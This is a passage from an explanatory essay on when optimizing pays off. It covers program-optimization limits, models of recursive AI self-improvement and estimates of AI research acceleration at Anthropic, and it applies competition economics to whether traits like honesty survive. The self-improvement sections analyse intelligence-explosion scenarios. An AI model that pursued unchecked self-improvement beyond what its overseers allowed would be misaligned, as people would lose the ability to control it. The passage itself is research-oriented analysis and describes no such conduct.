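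In a simplified example, version 0 of a program needs 1,000,000 steps for one input, and each later version halves the main computation but adds 10,000 steps of preparation. Version 6 is the best for this input, taking 75,625 steps to version 7's 77,812. For an input on which version 0 needs 100 million steps, version 13 is the best. As inputs grow, each version eventually becomes slower than the next, but there is a best version for any given input size, so an agent that meets only small inputs in its limited life has no use for the later versions.

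Blum's theorem therefore rules out a final, perfect program only for an agent whose problems can be arbitrarily large. It also concerns functions that Blum constructed for the proof, and ordinary tasks may not behave like them. The theorem shows that faster programs exist but provides no general way to find them.

The other obstacle is more practical. Before replacing a part with a faster one, the agent would like to know that both do the same job, but no method can determine this for every pair of programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect test of equivalence could be used to do this. For any program P, the test could compare a program that runs P and then prints 0 with one that prints 0 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when P stops, so the test would solve the problem that Turing proved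 unsolvable.

No optimizer can always find the fastest or shortest version of a program. Any program that runs forever and produces no output is equivalent to a one-line endless loop. An optimizer that always found the shortest version would reduce every such program to that loop. We could then tell which programs never stop, but no algorithm can determine this for every program.

These proofs cover all programs at once, but an agent can often prove that two particular programs are equivalent, for instance when the new one only rearranges the old one in a way that preserves the result. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle the agent could check every state it might be in. But a part that takes a single 64-bit number as input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. The agent has to either find a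 proof or run a sample of tests and accept some risk of a hidden fault. In both cases, checking adds to the time the search takes.

### Whether irrationalities survive

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expected self-improving systems to go a long way towards perfect rationality. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that such a system will see its own irrationalities as obstacles to its goals, whatever those goals are, and remove them. Even if only some of its parts reason well, those parts will try to extend their way of reasoning to the rest, so he thought self-modification would mostly make systems more rational. He also pointed out that a change to oneself lasts, so its benefits accumulate over the system's whole future, which makes n in the stopping condition very large.

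Suppose an agent prefers option A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives up an hour of computing for each exchange it prefers. It can trade its way back to the option it started with, having lost three hours. If this happens ten times a year, the agent loses 150 hours in five years, so it shouldn't spend 5,000 hours finding and removing the fault. If a trader notices the fault and takes the agent through the cycle 1,000 times a day, the agent loses 3,000 hours a day, and the repair would save more than 5,000 hours within two days.

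Omohundro's argument is convincing for faults that cause large losses. He also accepted that full rationality usually takes too much computation, and that real systems will approximate it and put their effort where it matters most. His view therefore allows a system to rationally leave some parts unoptimized. A system that follows his advice would keep the circular preference for as long as nobody exploited it, and whether rivals would do so depends on competition.

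### When improvements make the next search cheaper

The calculations so far assume that every search takes the same amount of time. In that case, only a limited number of searches can save more time than they take. An agent with 5,000,000 hours of work can't save more than 5,000,000 hours, so if each search takes at least 5,000 hours, fewer than 1,000 searches can save more time than they take. But an agent that uses its improved program to look for the next improvement may search faster each time, and may also take on more work, in which case its gains compound.

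Economists describe this with a model of innovation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of the agent's programs and R the research input, meaning the amount of effective work that goes into improving them. The growth rate of A is

k R<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>−β</sup>,

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much more progress comes from more research. It is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises.

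If R doesn't change, the growth rate falls as A rises, because the easy improvements are found first. But if the agent does its own research, a more efficient program does more research in the same number of hours. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows how many years each doubling of efficiency takes if the first doubling takes one year.

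| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.81 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 11.24 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. No real system could do this, so something must eventually weaken the feedback, such as a shortage of hardware or an algorithm already close to its limit.

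The exponents also determine whether the search stops being worthwhile. To gain the next 1% at the same pace, the agent needs computing hours proportional to A<sup>β/λ − 1</sup>. If β is twice λ, the hours rise in proportion to A. A search that takes 10,000 hours today and is worth 25,000 will then break even when efficiency reaches 2.5 times today's level, or 250 times with 100 copies. If β is half of λ, the search takes half as many hours once efficiency has quadrupled, and the hours keep falling while the exponents hold. Search must therefore eventually use more computing than it returns if improvements get harder faster than the agent gets better at finding them. Otherwise, this happens only if the agent runs into some other limit.

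The search for self-improvements can remain worthwhile after growth slows. In the bottom row of the table, efficiency keeps rising as long as the agent has the resources for the research, and each search may still return more resources than it uses.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of feedback with a delay between an improvement and its effect on research productivity. The delay includes the time needed to validate the new system. Even if the gain is strong enough to overcome rising difficulty, an agent that needs a year for each round will accelerate much more slowly than one that needs a month.

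Sceptics about self-improvement point to the history of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had already answered arguments of this type in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He held that the important quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much better a mind becomes at improving itself when it uses its gains for further improvement. Past science doesn't provide a direct measure of this, because human brains stayed the same while discoveries accumulated.

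The chip figures show why both sides can be right. Doubling every two years for forty years makes about 20 doublings, so an 18-fold increase in researchers means each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the last, and ideas did get harder to find. But if the designers had been programs whose speed doubled with each generation of chips, their work would have grown by 100% per doubling, far more than the 15% needed. This comparison is too favourable to Yudkowsky, since designers also need factories and physical experiments, which faster thinking does little to speed up.

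Yudkowsky also took human evolution as evidence that larger brains did not bring steeply diminishing returns, since our ancestors' brains grew several times larger over a few million years. This is weak evidence about λ and β because natural selection is very different from a program editing itself. He did not claim to have settled the matter, and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns so that others could check them against history.

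### Estimates for AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to research on AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that if AI systems took over all of AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. That is a strong condition, because the systems of the time had trouble with long, loosely defined tasks. Sceptics reply that experiments and training runs take a fixed amount of computing however clever the researcher is. Eth and Davidson answered that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient, so both could keep getting faster.

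The most detailed calculation comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They dropped the assumption that research input rises in proportion to efficiency. In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI system, and the more capable system adds to research. Growth accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

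- the return to research, which is λ/β;
- the percentage by which research input rises when capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

They estimated the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research input. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and estimated the last number at 6.5. The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research input by at least 15%.

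To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues noted that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, had reported being four times as productive with AI as without it. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research also requires computing, so the true figure is probably lower. If engineers' work accounts for a third of research input, for example, the figure would be about 3% per point.

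The threshold is uncertain too. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Other researchers have estimated the yearly gain for the whole process of building a model, and the table applies the same formula to their figures, still assuming that research input triples.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
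|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough but 3% would not. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's writers called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that the contribution per point has increased recently, so an average since February 2025 may understate its current value.

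They describe several ways in which an acceleration could fizzle out. For example, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each take half of the training time, Amdahl's law means that AI can never save more than half of that time. AI may also be good at tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster, and much worse at choosing what to investigate. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI could help with the rest.

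METR studied how the cost of a search rises in a small case, a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, contributors had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that fail, and costs about $2,500. It called the estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, a company should pay for another 1% only when it expects to spend more than $250,000 on such training.

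Six AI models then worked on the already fast version with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much earlier than people did. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones.

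### A speed-up inside one company

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic estimated in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of 1.5 or more. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company between August and October, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, and published the results in November.

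METR estimated that since October 2025, the test scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

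The estimate depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The scores also cover well-specified tasks, where Cunningham and colleagues would expect AI to improve soonest.

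The 80% is harder to assess. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's reply that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but keep competitors from learning how to go faster.

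Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this effect is much larger than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If employees' work is a third of research input and nothing else changes, they would have to be about five times as productive to raise the total 1.7 times. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

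That doubling could pass the 15% threshold, but only if the two models score close together on the index. If the reports measured research input directly, the newer model would have to score less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. If employees' work is only a third of the input, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed when they discounted the fourfold figure.

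METR's figure isn't a direct test of the threshold either. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether growth would accelerate if the number of people and the amount of computing stayed the same, but at Anthropic both were growing. People also still direct the work. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reported in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026) that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

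Lifland and colleagues nevertheless expect that by some point in 2027, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than its human ones, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Several of their methods extrapolate recent trends linearly or exponentially, which assumes that the easy improvements won't run out first. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. That forecast underestimated progress, but a model that was so far off over three months is a poor basis for confidence about the next twelve.

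## Whether agents with unoptimized parts survive competition

An agent that leaves part of itself unoptimized gives up whatever an improvement would have saved. It may also fall behind rivals that found the improvement, because they can use the savings to grow. Some economists have concluded that competition eventually removes everyone who doesn't optimize.

### The survival argument

As Conlisk summarizes it, the claim is that agents who do not optimize will not survive. Its best-known versions come from the economists Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953). Friedman didn't think people solve the equations in economic models. He and Savage, who later posed the problem about the digit of pi, had compared decision makers to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered the laws of physics. Firms might likewise run on habit and hunches, but those whose habits earned the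 most would expand and the others would close. An economist could then predict how the survivors behave by assuming they optimize.

For competition to select the best-run firms, profitable firms have to grow, keep the habits that made them profitable, and go on facing conditions that suit those habits. Suppose firm A earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests 30% of its profit, while firm B earns 8% and reinvests 50%. A is better run, but it grows by only 3% a year while B grows by 4%. According to Conlisk, the economist James Meade showed in 1964 that people who invest more efficiently need not build up wealth faster, because saving matters too. Later models of asset markets found that traders who take on "too much" risk can earn higher returns than fully rational traders and come to dominate the market.

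Conlisk names the economist Sidney Winter among the main critics of the survival argument. In a 1971 model inspired by Simon's satisficing, Winter showed that competition can eliminate all firms except those that behave as if they optimized, but only under strong conditions. Satisficing alone isn't enough, because a firm that meets its aspiration level has no reason to look for anything better. It improves only when rivals push its profit below that level, which doesn't happen if all the firms in the industry are equally mediocre.

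The argument is weaker still for individuals. Firms fail for lack of profit, but Conlisk remarks that obituaries seldom attribute a death to suboptimization. People who shop or work inefficiently just live on less. He also doubts that swindlers force people to correct their faults, since a person can hang up the phone and keep the faulty rule. Likewise, Omohundro's agent with circular preferences should leave its fault alone if refusing to deal with the trader who exploits it takes less than the 5,000 hours needed for a repair.

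### Costly optimizers and cheap imitators

The survival argument also leaves out the cost of optimizing. Conlisk's *Costly Optimizers versus Cheap Imitators* (1980) compares agents who pay to find the best decision with agents who save the money by copying. Each way of deciding has its own fixed cost, and the population shifts between them over time.

A hypothetical example shows how optimizers and imitators can both persist. Suppose the best price for a product goes up or down by $1 each round with equal probability, and a firm loses $2 times the square of its pricing error. An optimizer pays $8 a round to find the best price. An imitator pays nothing and charges what another firm, picked at random, charged in the previous round. That price is one round out of date if the other firm was an optimizer, and older if it was an imitator. When a share x of the firms optimizes, imitated prices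 are 1/x rounds old on average. The average squared error grows by 1 with each round of age, so an imitator loses an average of 2/x dollars a round.

| Share of optimizers | Average age of an imitated price | Imitator's loss | Optimizer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 rounds | $20 | $8 |
| 20% | 5 rounds | $10 | $8 |
| 25% | 4 rounds | $8 | $8 |
| 50% | 2 rounds | $4 | $8 |
| Nearly 100% | 1 round | $2 | $8 |

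If firms switch to whichever type does better, the share of optimizers settles at 25%. With fewer optimizers, copied prices are so old that some imitators gain by optimizing, and with more, copied prices are fresh enough that some optimizers gain by copying. In general the share settles at v/c, where v is the loss for each round of a price's age and c is the cost of optimizing. If c is below v, everyone optimizes. If the best price stopped changing, one firm could find it once and all the others could copy it from then on.

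When 25% of firms optimize, every firm loses $8 a round, the same as if all of them did. The average loss would be only $6 if half of them optimized, but an optimizer could then save $4 by becoming an imitator, so the share of optimizers would fall again.

Sethi and Franke (1995), in *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure*, studied a similar contest in a model of a whole economy, where each agent's best output depends on what the others produce. Some agents form expectations by a free rule that adapts to experience, and others pay to get their expectations right. Those who pay do better when optimizing is cheap. Jost and Li (2013) analysed a repeated game in which players learned either for themselves or by imitation. Imitation could spread through a mixed population, and its share changed from generation to generation.

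Optimizing can be a disadvantage even when it uses no resources. Schipper's *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot oligopoly* models firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make. Optimizers choose the best output given what the others made last time, and imitators copy whichever firm earned the most. Firms also make occasional mistakes. In the long run, the imitators are better off than the optimizers.

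A market with two firms shows how this can happen. Suppose the price is $12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If each firm makes 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. Now the imitator makes 6 by mistake. The price falls to $2, and the imitator earns $12 and the optimizer $8. The imitator earned less than before but more than its rival, so it sticks with 6. The optimizer's best reply to 6 is 3, which raises the price to $3. The imitator now earns $18 and the optimizer $9. By making its best reply each round, the optimizer leaves the imitator with most of the market.

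*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) reached a related result for agents who inherit their behaviour. Those who inherit the rule "choose the best reply to what the population did last time" need not drive out those who inherit a dominated strategy, meaning one that an alternative beats whatever the other players do.

### Paying for information

Financial markets have the same structure. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, asked whether prices could ever reflect everything that traders are able to find out. In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one with return

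u = θ + ε.

A trader can learn θ by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. When informed traders find that θ is high, they buy and push the price up, so traders who haven't paid can learn something about θ from the price. They can't learn θ exactly, because the price also moves with random changes in the supply of the asset, and they can't tell the two causes apart.

Information becomes less valuable as more traders buy it, because the price reveals more of it and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. The share of informed traders therefore settles where both groups expect to do equally well after paying for information. Uninformed traders correspond to the imitators, and c is the cost of optimizing.

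Grossman and Stiglitz solved the model for traders with a particular attitude to risk. Let ρ<sup>2</sup> be the squared correlation between the price and θ, which is 1 when the price reveals θ completely. As long as some traders pay and others don't, their solution implies

1 − ρ<sup>2</sup> = (e<sup>2ac</sup> − 1)/n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Suppose n is 1 and e<sup>2ac</sup> is 1.1. The right-hand side is then 0.10, so the price leaves 10% of the variation in θ unexplained. If information costs twice as much, this rises to 21%.

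The randomness of supply doesn't appear in the formula. If the swings in supply become twice as large, twice as many traders pay for information, and the price reveals as much as before. But if supply doesn't vary at all, the price reveals all the information and nobody has a reason to pay for it. Once nobody pays, the price reveals nothing and paying becomes worthwhile again, provided that c is low enough, so the model has no equilibrium. Where information is costly, some errors have to remain in a competitive market's prices, because informed traders make their money by correcting them.

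### How small advantages compound

In these models, optimizing loses value as it becomes more common. But some improvements keep their value however many agents have them, such as making a program do the same work in fewer steps. If agents also put what they save into growth, small differences compound. An agent that grows 1% faster per round than its rival is 2.7 times as large after 100 rounds and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. If such agents start as one in a thousand of the population, they make up half of it after about 700 rounds.

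An agent can be right to turn down an improvement that would add 1% to its resources each round. Suppose finding the improvement takes 10% of the agent's resources. Over five rounds it would add only about 5%, so an agent that looks five rounds ahead shouldn't search for it. A rival with a longer horizon searches, catches up after 11 rounds, and is 2.4 times as large as the first agent after 100. Both have followed the stopping condition correctly, but the rival dominates.

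That calculation assumes that the agent searches only once. If the environment changes so that the improvement stops working, the agent must search again. The table compares an agent that always renews its 1% advantage, spending 10% of its resources each time, with a rival that never searches.

| How long each improvement works | Size relative to the rival after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.56 |
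| 20 rounds | 108 |
| 50 rounds | About 2,500 |
| Permanently | About 19,000 |

An improvement that lasts 10 rounds returns less than it took to find, while one that lasts 20 returns enough for the agents using it to take over. Frequent change can therefore help or hurt optimizers. In the pricing example, it raised their share because old answers lost value while the cost of finding a new one stayed the same. But an agent that has to search again after every change may do better to keep a general-purpose rule that never needs replacing.

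Copying also limits the lead. If the rival can copy a permanent improvement for free after 20 rounds, the two then grow at the same rate, and the agent that searched stays about 10% ahead. If the rival can copy it after 10 rounds, the searcher ends up slightly behind and would have done better to wait for someone else to search.

### Slack

Slack is the room that imperfect competition leaves for traits that don't help an agent compete. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Studies On Slack* (2020) that some slack can eventually make agents better competitors. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that can evolve an eye only in three steps. Each part of the eye makes the animal eat 1% more, and the parts are useless until all three are present. If the fittest animal always survives and the least fit always dies, a lineage with one part dies out before it can acquire the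 second. If luck plays a larger role, some lineages last long enough to evolve complete eyes, and those animals then win easily.

Firms and researchers can be in the same position. An agent that has to match its rivals every round can't give up 10% of its resources for an improvement that takes 11 rounds to make up the loss, however large the gain later becomes. Intense competition may then preserve an unoptimized part. Alexander suggests that this is why a researcher whose job comes up for review every year writes fashionable papers instead of starting a long project, and why monopolies such as Bell Labs' parent company could afford research that took decades to pay off. Investors can also provide slack by lending against future profits.

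A commenter on the essay objects that surviving the disadvantageous intermediate stage is the easy part. Evolution can change an organism in hundreds of thousands of ways, almost none of which lead towards an eye. In nature, partial eyes help mainly because their small benefits steer evolution towards full eyes. In terms of the stopping condition, slack gives an agent the resources to search but doesn't make the search any more likely to succeed. The commenter makes the same point about companies, noting that Xerox and Bell Labs directed much of their research towards their own businesses.

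No single agent can create slack for itself by competing less, because the others will outgrow it. Alexander illustrates this with animals that can carry a shield against a solar flare that comes once in an eon. Shielded animals need 1% more food, so the unshielded ones take over between flares, and the next flare kills nearly all of them.

Compounding the advantage of unshielded animals shows how often flares would have to come to keep the shield common. Suppose one animal in a thousand is unshielded just after a flare, and unshielded animals multiply 1% faster per generation.

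| Generations between flares | Share still shielded when the next one comes |
|---|---|
| 300 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 2,000 | About 1 in 440,000 |

A protection that slows growth lasts only if the danger returns before unprotected agents have had time to multiply. According to the essay *Fruit of Preterition*, chance can also weaken selection enough for steady strategies to beat ones that grow fast but run a large risk of extinction. If growing 1% faster brings a 1% chance of destruction each round, a lineage that does so has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 rounds.

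Alexander's remedy is a second layer of competition, between groups whose rules bind their members. Universities that compete for good research, for instance, might adopt tenure, which gives their staff slack. The evidence for this is thin. A commenter points out that tenure spread through teachers' labour organizing, centuries after the first universities. Alexander also describes an experiment in which scientists favoured groups of insects that kept their numbers low, and says the insects became cannibals instead of having fewer offspring. The commenter quotes the original 1976 study, which found that some groups became more cannibalistic, but others developed more slowly or had fewer young. Selection between groups therefore produced some of the restraint the scientists had hoped for.

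### What the cost of optimizing can protect

Alexander explains why weak competition protects traits that don't help an agent compete. Such traits might also survive when finding and changing them would use more resources than it would save. The trait could be a harmless habit, or something the agent cares about for its own sake, such as honesty or the welfare of strangers. This conclusion about values does not appear in the works above, but how far it holds depends on both the stopping condition and the compounding calculation.

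Suppose an agent spends 1% of its resources on helping strangers. Its accounts list this spending, so the agent can find it without searching and knows in advance how much it would save by stopping. The resources needed for search therefore give this trait almost no protection. Now suppose another agent never deceives anyone, and loses a few deals worth 0.01% of its resources as a result. Its accounts don't list deals it never considered, so to measure the loss it would have to examine a great many decisions, which could easily use more than 0.01% of its resources. The resources needed for optimizing protect traits whose effects are small and spread over many decisions. Small errors near an optimum are safe for a similar reason, because the payoff there is nearly flat and correcting them gains little.

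An agent may keep an unoptimized trait because it is hard to find and remove, but that difficulty doesn't protect the trait against competition from rivals that never had it. If these rivals grow faster by the share of resources that the trait uses, their lead depends only on that share and on time.

| Resources the trait uses | Rival's relative size after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
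|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 21,000 | About 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Over 1,000 rounds, the honest agent hardly falls behind, while the one that helps strangers almost disappears from the population. Over 10,000 rounds, even a 0.01% disadvantage from honesty leaves the honest agent much smaller than its rivals. In practice, no agent in the first row reaches the last column, because growth runs into limits long before then.

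An agent that values helping strangers also has a reason to keep helping them that doesn't depend on how much computation search takes. It judges changes to itself by its present goals, as Schmidhuber's machine does, so it would count giving up the help as a loss. This prevents the agent from removing its own values, but it doesn't slow down its rivals. The agent could postpone the help and put everything into growth, and it would then grow as fast as a rival that doesn't value helping. But it would have to trust itself to resume helping later, and if the competition never ends, it may never get the chance.

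Some values do an agent no net harm. According to Conlisk's survey of this work, loyal people cooperate better, and someone who can't help blushing at a lie wins trust more easily. The economist Amartya Sen called the purely selfish agents of economic theory "rational fools" because they lack such advantages. The honest agent might gain more from partners who trust it than it loses in deals, and competition would then favour honesty. Here visibility helps the trait survive, because others must be able to see that the agent is honest.

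Visible spending that brings no such return needs outside protection, such as a rule that makes every competitor spend the same share. If all the agents have to spend 1% on strangers, none of them falls behind by doing it. Alexander stresses that such rules need a way to punish those who break them. Companies can fire people and states can jail them, but nobody stops foxes from breeding too fast for their supply of rabbits, so their numbers keep crashing.
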